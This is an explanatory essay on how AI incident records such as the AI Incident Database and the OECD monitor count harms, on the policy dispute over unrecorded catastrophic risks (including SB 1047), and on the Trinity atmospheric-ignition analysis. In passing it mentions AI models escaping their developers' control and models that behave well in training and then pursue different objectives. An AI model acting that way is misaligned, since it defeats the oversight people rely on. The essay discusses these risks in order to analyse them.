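# Incident Counts and Catastrophic AI Harms That Have Not Yet Occurred

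## What AI incident records count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and police arresting an innocent man because face-recognition software misidentified him. Several organisations keep public records of such events, hoping that developers and regulators will learn from them much as the aviation industry has learned from its accident records. People also cite the totals in arguments about how dangerous AI is. But the records don't include the gravest harms that people fear from AI, such as a pandemic engineered with its help or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems, because these have never happened. Whether we can still learn something about such catastrophes from incident counts, or have to estimate the risks by other means, depends first on what the records include.

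Two AI incident records matter most here. Human editors under the Responsible AI Collaborative compile the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated.

### From a news report to an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins with a document, most often a press article but sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice. Someone submits it through an online form, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. An incident is an event in which a source alleges that an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current editorial rules,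 which require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, an actual or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, editors apply a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI.

An event usually counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but it usually does not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

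The editor then checks whether the database already has the event. If it does, the editor adds the new article, lawsuit or official inquiry to the existing entry as another report, and the incident count stays the same. In late 2022 the database held more than 2,000 reports but only about 300 to 400 incidents. The editors do not investigate who is right, so an entry means that a public source made an allegation that passed the test, not that anyone was found at fault.

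### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its editors had a backlog of reports that they could not accept but were reluctant to discard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traced the problem to the database's definition of an incident. McGregor and colleagues called the definition "eventy" in a companion post because a risk had to cause harm before it could be included. Researchers had shown that small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, but this did not qualify because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. At least nine reports described Israeli security forces' use of face recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but they also had to wait because none documented a case of mistaken identity.

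They addressed this by adding a second category, the *issue*, which is an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected". They modeled it on computer security, where engineers list a known software weakness separately from any break-in that uses it. A third term, the *variant*, covers repeated incidents. If the checkpoint software misidentified hundreds of people, editors could not write up each case, so they can list later cases with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as variants of the first.

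By default, the current guide excludes forecasts, thought experiments and speculative scenarios that lack an event, as well as model failures that occur only in testing. A warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, however well-founded, therefore cannot count as an incident and can at most be classified as an issue.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's record instead starts from world news in general. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and if their labels differ from the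 group's, the most common label among the articles replaces it. A last step merges groups that appear to describe the same event. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm. It defines a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and this includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database records many of the same near misses as incidents.

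A hazard in this sense need not involve a malfunction or any particular AI system. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry for 2 December 2026 on a warning by Elon Musk that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. The software labelled it a hazard, with death as the type of harm. The OECD's total therefore includes human extinction, but only as a news item about a fear. Ten such warnings in a month could add ten hazards to the total without any change in the danger.

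### Two totals for the same world

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its main series of incident counts from the AI Incident Database. Annual counts stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts are not final because editors keep adding old events to past years. By the end of July 2026, entry numbers in the database had reached 1618.

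*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, at least fifteen of which concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, and then worked backwards through the local press. The new entries also include a wrongful arrest from 2021. A jump in the database over three months can thus reflect where an editor happened to look rather than a rise in harm, and Atherton cautions against reading such clusters as frequencies.

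The OECD's total is much larger. On 5 December 2026 it was about 19,660 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,050 when the OECD page carried entries from mid-September, an increase of more than 30 a day. Hazards explain only part of the difference. Stanford HAI also charted the OECD's incidents without the hazards and found 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The six-month average was 326 a month, a pace of about 3,900 a year. The OECD's definition is also the stricter one on near misses, which it does not count as incidents. Much of the gap must come from how the reports are collected, since the OECD gathers them automatically in many languages, while the AI Incident Database has a handful of editors who rely heavily on English-language media.

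Whether AI caused 362 harmful events in a year or ten times as many depends on what qualifies as an event, how much harm it must cause to count, and when two reports describe the same event, so neither figure is the true number of AI incidents.

### Count, rate, severity and probability

Even with a fixed definition, a rising count has several possible causes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three that raw counts run together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The second of these is *exposure*, the number of occasions, or the length of time, on which the harm could really have happened. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a *rate*. As a rough formula:

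recorded count = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Suppose a city has a fleet of driverless taxis, and that every incident reaches the record.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Incidents (count) | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per 100,000 trips (rate) | 10 | 5 |

The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, so a newspaper could truthfully report twice as many incidents and the operator could truthfully say that each trip had become safer. If instead only half of the first year's incidents had been recorded, the true number would have been 200 in both years, and the rate would have fallen by three quarters, from 20 to 5 per 100,000 trips.

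Aviation has the exposure figures needed to compare harm with use. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. For AI, the amount of use is mostly guesswork, since companies seldom publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds use growing substantially faster, which would mean that incidents are falling relative to use. The direction held up under many changes of method, but the size of the effect is much less certain because the incident index mixes harms that occurred with misuse that companies blocked and with claims in lawsuits.

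An incident count also leaves out *severity*, the amount of harm in an event, because each incident adds one to the total however harmful it was. Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly had a role. Incident 1503 is a college graduation in Arizona where a name-reading system skipped or mispronounced graduates' names.

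Entries also differ in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The model found two entries for 2024, covering two harms, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The 2025 estimate is so high because a few entries described whole populations of users. Weighting entries by severity would help if people could agree on the weights. In a small pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

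Most people want to know the *probability* of an incident. If conditions stay as they were in the second year, the taxis' incident rate implies a chance of about 1 in 20,000 on the next trip. That estimate relies on millions of similar trips. The same method doesn't work for a kind of accident the fleet has never had, such as a software fault that sends every car through a red light at once. Zero such accidents in four million trips gives a rate of zero, but this doesn't make the accident impossible. It is harder to determine what four million trips without one do establish, and that is the question that matters for catastrophes.

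### How large a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" covers a very wide range of harm. In the OECD's scheme, a single death is enough for a *serious* incident, while an AI *disaster* disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Human extinction, the most extreme case, would have a death toll more than a hundred million times the California threshold.

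Analysts have past cases to reason from for the lower of these thresholds, but not for extinction. Accidents that kill 50 people are familiar from the history of aircraft, mines and chemical plants, even if none involves an advanced AI model.

AI has clearly not caused human extinction, but it is unclear whether the record already includes a catastrophe that meets California's lower threshold. One of the AI Incident Database's examples of an incident is a trading algorithm that causes a "flash crash" in which billions of dollars pass between parties. That exceeds $1 billion, though transferring money is not the same as destroying property. The AI system's role in the strike on the Iranian school is also uncertain, because the database lists it only as reported. Whether an AI catastrophe on California's scale has "never happened" depends partly on how one resolves such cases.

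Some events near that scale may also stay out of public view. SB 53 requires a few developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control to the state, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not require public disclosure. Smaller harms can also be missing from public records, such as when a screening program rejects a job applicant who never learns why. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that a lack of entries is not evidence that a country or an industry has had no incidents.

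Incident records leave out two kinds of harm: those that happened but were not recorded, and those that have not happened yet. The definition of an issue includes both in the phrase "yet to occur or be detected". Better reporting can reduce the number of unrecorded harms, and researchers can try to estimate that number, but no improvement in reporting can add a catastrophe that has not happened.

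## The view that policy should rest on recorded harms

Some critics of the AI industry think lawmakers should concentrate on harms that have already happened, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, and stop worrying about catastrophes that have only been forecast. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the AI researcher Joy Buolamwini are among the best known. In 2024 several members of Congress made a similar argument against a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. These critics rely on documented cases rather than incident counts, so unreliable totals matter little to them.

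### Why start with harms that have happened

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters for a theft someone else had committed. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's licence to a frame from a surveillance video. The detectives did not acknowledge the mistake until Williams held the printed frame next to his face. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna contrast his case with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Nobody could check these answers as the detectives could check the match against Williams's face. Bender and Hanna describe such estimates as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact".

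Recorded harms also have victims who may deserve a remedy. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini (2023) points to software that wrongly labels people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) reports that police falsely arrested Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid because of AI. A court can compensate them but not the victims of a disaster that has not occurred, although a good law might prevent that disaster.

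Investigators can also look for the cause of a documented harm. Most of the known false matches in face recognition involve Black people, according to Bender and Hanna. In KQED's 2025 interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna recalled research by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru which found that face-analysis systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A police force that knows this can test software on different groups before buying it, or forbid arrests based on a match alone, and then see whether wrongful arrests fall. Measures against a catastrophe can't be checked this way, because if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the measures may have worked or they may have been unnecessary.

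The critics also complain that nobody can refute speculative claims. In the KQED interview, Bender objected to "citations to the future", her name for excusing AI's present faults with promises about what it will do later. She and Hanna made a related complaint in their 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but outsiders could not test this because the company would not describe the data. They wrote that "AI doomers" then cite this "junk science" as grounds for fear. They think the fear serves the companies because it makes their products seem very powerful. Buolamwini suggests that companies with such fears could prove their sincerity by not releasing the tools.

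This argument is weaker than the others. A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and some warnings can be tested before anyone is hurt. For example, researchers can measure whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen. An undated prediction of human extinction is much harder to refute.

### Priority is not the same as low risk

These arguments support giving recorded harms priority, which does not require believing that catastrophes are unlikely. People often confuse this position with the claim that the absence of catastrophes from the record is evidence that the risk is low.

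The objection that some events have no precedent applies only to the low-risk claim. A new kind of catastrophe cannot appear in the record before it first happens, so anyone who treats its absence as evidence of low risk must explain why it would probably have happened by now if the risk were high. The priority claim, at least in its moderate form, needs no such explanation. Someone who wants to spend nothing on preventing catastrophes must believe that they are very unlikely or that prevention is hopeless, and the harms of face recognition are not evidence for either belief.

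Buolamwini mainly argues that existing harms should take priority. She doesn't believe that AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents, but she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems" and supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. At one point she goes further and calls AI systems with demonstrated harms "more dangerous" than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". The fact that these harms are real is a good reason to act on them now, but it doesn't establish that the systems causing them are more dangerous, because that also depends on how likely the hypothetical harm is and how many people it would affect.

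Bender and Hanna say the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they write, "AI is not going to kill us all, but climate change might." They argue that the fear presupposes artificial general intelligence, a concept they consider poorly defined, which refers to a system that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. In the Scientific American essay, they also wrote that large language models understand nothing and cannot reason. Because they don't infer the low risk from a lack of recorded catastrophes, the objection about unprecedented events doesn't apply to their argument. But their argument depends on what AI systems can do, which is far more now than in 2023, and it has little bearing on people using AI to build weapons.

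Their example of climate change also shows that they don't always require recorded harm. They expect the world to miss its target of keeping warming well below 2°C, and much of the damage they fear has not happened yet. If climate projections should inform policy and p(doom) should not, the reason must be the quality of the evidence rather than whether the harm has already occurred.

### The dispute over SB 1047

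In 2024, California's legislature had to decide what counts as good enough evidence when it debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt. It targeted harms including mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did over $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to test their models for such dangers and take reasonable steps against them.

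Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She added that the standard tests on which the bill relied did not yet exist, and asked the legislature to set it aside for further study. On 15 August, she and seven other Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which criticises such demands for evidence, quotes the same sentence about "little scientific evidence" from a letter by Lofgren and others to Newsom. In another letter on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) complained of a "lack of evidentiary basis" and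 cited Bender's testimony to Congress.

Lofgren's sentence could mean that advanced models had not yet caused such harm, or that there was little reason to think they could. Her footnote gives limited support for the second reading. It cites Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reviews research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, to assess the *marginal risk* of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is the risk that such models add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. The paper judges this risk low in some cases, but finds that most studies did not assess it clearly. The lack of clear assessments does not show that the risk is low, and SB 1047 applied to closed models too.

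Lofgren was mostly arguing about the burden of proof. Someone can think a restrictive law needs good evidence without thinking the danger is small. She came closer to claiming that the risk is low when she discussed open models. She allowed that their risks might justify precautions but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a federal report that recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them for now, which is also sensible advice if nobody knows how large the risk is.

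The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter published by the industry group NetChoice, relied more directly on the lack of recorded cases. It called mass-casualty harms "theoretical" because there were "no real-world examples" of people using these models to cause them. Dismissing catastrophe helped companies resist a law in this case, although Bender and Hanna suspect that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* likens such arguments from missing evidence to the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. A high enough standard of evidence can also be used to argue against acting on recorded harms. The paper quotes Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and therefore no need for policy on it.

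Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that his bill was about existential risk and pointed to experts who had tested whether AI models could help make biological weapons. One found that the tools had improved greatly within a year. He also cited warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and the federal standards institute. None of this evidence was a recorded catastrophe, but the tests were observations of real systems and did not rely on a company's word. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported the bill and were worried about "the next generation of AI", which could not have had an incident record yet.

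Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also demanded that regulation be "based on empirical evidence and science", a phrase that critics of the veto often quote. The evidence he wanted was an analysis of AI systems' capabilities and where they were heading, rather than a tally of past harms. He objected mainly to selecting models by size and cost, which might miss dangerous smaller models and burden harmless uses of large ones. His veto therefore does not support the low-risk claim, and it left open how much evidence short of a disaster is enough. An expert report for California took up that question in 2025.

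### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The case for putting existing harms first matters most if attention is scarce. Buolamwini argues that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Lofgren described SB 1047 as "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical risks. Wiener answered that Californian bills usually deal with one problem at a time, and listed nine other bills, including ones on deepfakes and automated decisions. About 30 AI bills were still before the legislature. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. SB 1047 did not stop California from legislating on present harms, though nobody knows how lawmakers would otherwise have used the time they spent on it.

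In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the Californian bills as part of a broader assessment of the "distraction argument". They take four supposed effects of talk about existential risk, such as more investment in AI, and ask whether each exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would draw attention away from current harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk about existential risk does. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and much of their evidence is examples rather than measurements.

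Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be, though not every study used all three measures.

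Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third and largest study found no such fall. In the third study, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the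 immediate harms as more likely.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about biased software or misinformation. But Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislators. Survey participants can rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation has to divide a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure research funding or lawmakers' time, and five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about how institutions set agendas or use money and expertise.

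The news media, at least, do not seem preoccupied with extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risks made up a small part of reporting on AI's harms, well behind societal and legal risks. None of these studies has a comparable measurement for funders and legislatures. Such a study would need to compare how they divided their money and time before and after warnings of catastrophe became prominent. It would also need to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

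## The view that risks without a record must be estimated

Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe accept that no incident record contains one. They think the risk has to be estimated because society must decide what to do about a catastrophe before one happens. Philosophers developed this argument about threats to humanity in general, long before chatbots, and expert reports on AI policy now use versions of it.

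### Why trial and error does not work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential early version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to live with floods, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them and then changing their habits, but nobody can learn from extinction this way. Bostrom therefore wanted people to look for new threats and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

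A disaster that has never happened has no observed frequency, so Bostrom relied on *subjective probability*, a number expressing how strongly a person believes something given what they know. In this sense, people face a risk whenever they can't rule a disaster out, even if it later turns out to have been physically impossible. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people had worried would ignite the atmosphere.

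*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) added a psychological reason to distrust experience. It cited research from 1962 on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees made floods rarer but also made people less careful, so each flood did far more damage and the average yearly loss went up. Yudkowsky suspected that people similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

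That is an extrapolation from floods, and the same chapter describes an error in the other direction. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. Another group judged the chance of both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Detail could likewise make a story about AI taking over seem more plausible than it is. These biases are a reason to check an estimate, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

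In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that unprecedented risks lack well-founded probabilities. He still published his own estimates, including a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, because he thought words such as "serious" would leave readers with very different ideas of the odds.

### The argument in five steps

Critics of the argument disagree with it at different points:

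1. Some harms from AI would be the first of their kind and impossible to reverse. Bender and Hanna reject this for extinction, because they don't believe AI could cause it.
2. An incident count registers such a harm only after it has happened. This matters less to people who expect smaller accidents to give enough warning.
3. Decisions about the technology fall due before then. The investor Martin Casado, whom *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes, would keep to existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI. He assumes that society can afford to wait for them.
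4. Every decision, including a decision to wait, presupposes some view of the odds. Some advocates of precaution deny this and look for safeguards that would be worth having across a wide range of odds.
5. People should therefore state their view of the odds so that others can examine it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that such estimates are "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate them.

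The claim that waiting presupposes a view of the odds carries much of the argument, and a simple calculation shows how far it holds. Suppose a safety law would cost $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the law, then:

average damage prevented = 0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion

This exceeds the law's cost if *p* is above 0.002, or 1 in 500. A legislator who accepts these figures but votes against the law because of its cost is acting as if *p* were lower than that.

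The legislator only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 1 in 500. Someone who votes no because the law wouldn't work hasn't taken a position on the odds. The calculation also becomes less useful as the harm grows. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the threshold would fall to 1 in 500,000, and few people could confidently say whether they think the odds are above or below that.

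### How policy reports use the argument

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to help California develop its approach to AI. The following June, the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that officials can base policy on more than observed harms. They can also use comparisons with past cases, computer simulations, and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. As an example of reliable prediction without a record, the report pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm.

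Bommasani and colleagues adopted a distinction from an international scientific review between risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams and biased decisions, and risks with "unclear but growing" evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought the second kind of danger was decades away, while others thought it could cause society-wide harm within months. The group recommended public disclosure by AI companies, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms. Their report therefore supports looking beyond past harm, but it does not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe or call for others to do so.

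*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, goes further and argues that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers more readily study effects that are easy to measure, and a system can work well for years before its first major failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and the paper says this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Casper and his colleagues fear that a narrow focus on the evidence so far could lead to a similar disaster with AI.

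The Challenger accident shows that a good record can mislead, but it doesn't show how often, since many machines that run well for years keep running well. The example is persuasive partly because everyone knows how it ended. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the shuttle's rubber seals, without knowing which of them mattered.

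Casper and his co-authors mainly want governments to learn more about AI risks, and they list 15 aims for laws that would help people identify and study them. They also criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and others for its vague proposals and its demand for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo. But Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate evidence, so the two groups largely agree on what governments should do next.

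The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules ease this dilemma because they cost little and a legislature can repeal them. Eventually, though, officials will face a worrying but inconclusive test result and have to judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify restricting a model.

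### Is AI like a nuclear weapon before the first explosion?

The California group's nuclear example is correct, but it proves less about AI than it may seem to. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before July 1945, but physicists had measured the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits, and they had run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. They could predict the explosion because it followed from laws they had already tested.

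Critics of AI forecasts say that nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers have no tested theory for predicting how a model will behave once it is much more capable than today's. Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and say that its tests are less rigorous than those in older fields.

The comparison works better for some AI risks than for others. Past epidemics show what a lethal and contagious virus can do, and testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with the steps needed to make one. No comparable body of knowledge exists about loss of control. Researchers have seen models behave well in training and then pursue different objectives, but they can't use this to calculate what a more powerful system would do.

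Also, physicists could calculate how much damage a bomb would do if it exploded, but not whether a government would use one. Many disputes about AI are about the second kind of question. Few people doubt that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, but they disagree about whether anyone will cause one with the help of AI.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb also had to consider a catastrophe that no record could have contained. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released by fusion might then heat the neighbouring air enough for more nuclei to fuse, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

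J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* dates his calculation to July 1942. Emil Konopinski later studied the question in more detail at Los Alamos.

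The fullest account of the reasoning is a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They asked whether heated air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and this energy escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". A reaction can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below 1.

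Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three authors made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought at all common. Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains. The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to about 1.6 at its lowest.

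The margin of 60 per cent applied only at around 100 billion degrees, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million. The hot region would also have to be large, because otherwise the fast particles from each fusion would escape before heating other nuclei. The report puts the necessary radius at 57 metres. To heat that much air sufficiently, a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. The bomb in the 1945 Trinity test contained about six kilograms. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that the required temperature was out of reach without bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration".

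Accounts differ on how certain the scientists could be before Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke write that the scientists could not rule out ignition because they had no measurements of the fusion reactions. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain and had worried that morning only that a component he had helped design might fail. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) records that the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world.

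Bethe's confidence seems reasonable. Although some measurements were missing, the physicists could assume the worst about fusion and still find that the reaction would die out. Their analysis might have overlooked something, as Konopinski and his co-authors admitted in 1946, when they wrote that the reaction might spread in some less simple way and that more work was "highly desirable".

Ord takes this possibility seriously because weapon designers made a large mistake about a different fusion reaction. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

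The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that did not rule out ignition by later weapons, some of which were a thousand times more powerful. The United States built an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s to measure the relevant reactions, and experiments there showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, which did not ignite the atmosphere either.

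### Compton's three in a million

The 1946 report gave no probability of catastrophe, but Compton apparently did, in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had shown it to be slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

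Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. Konopinski and his colleagues had compared energy gains with energy losses. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the losses were 60 per cent larger than the gains. Converting that factor into a chance of disaster requires an estimate of how likely the analysis was to be wrong by that much, and nobody had made one.

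Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Decades earlier, Bethe had said instead that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her, although he died only three years after the interview.

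The episode supports part of the case for estimation. The decision had to be made before there could be any record, and analysis gave the scientists good grounds for going ahead. But those grounds came from the physics. Compton's number added nothing to them and may have made a well-founded judgement look like a gamble.

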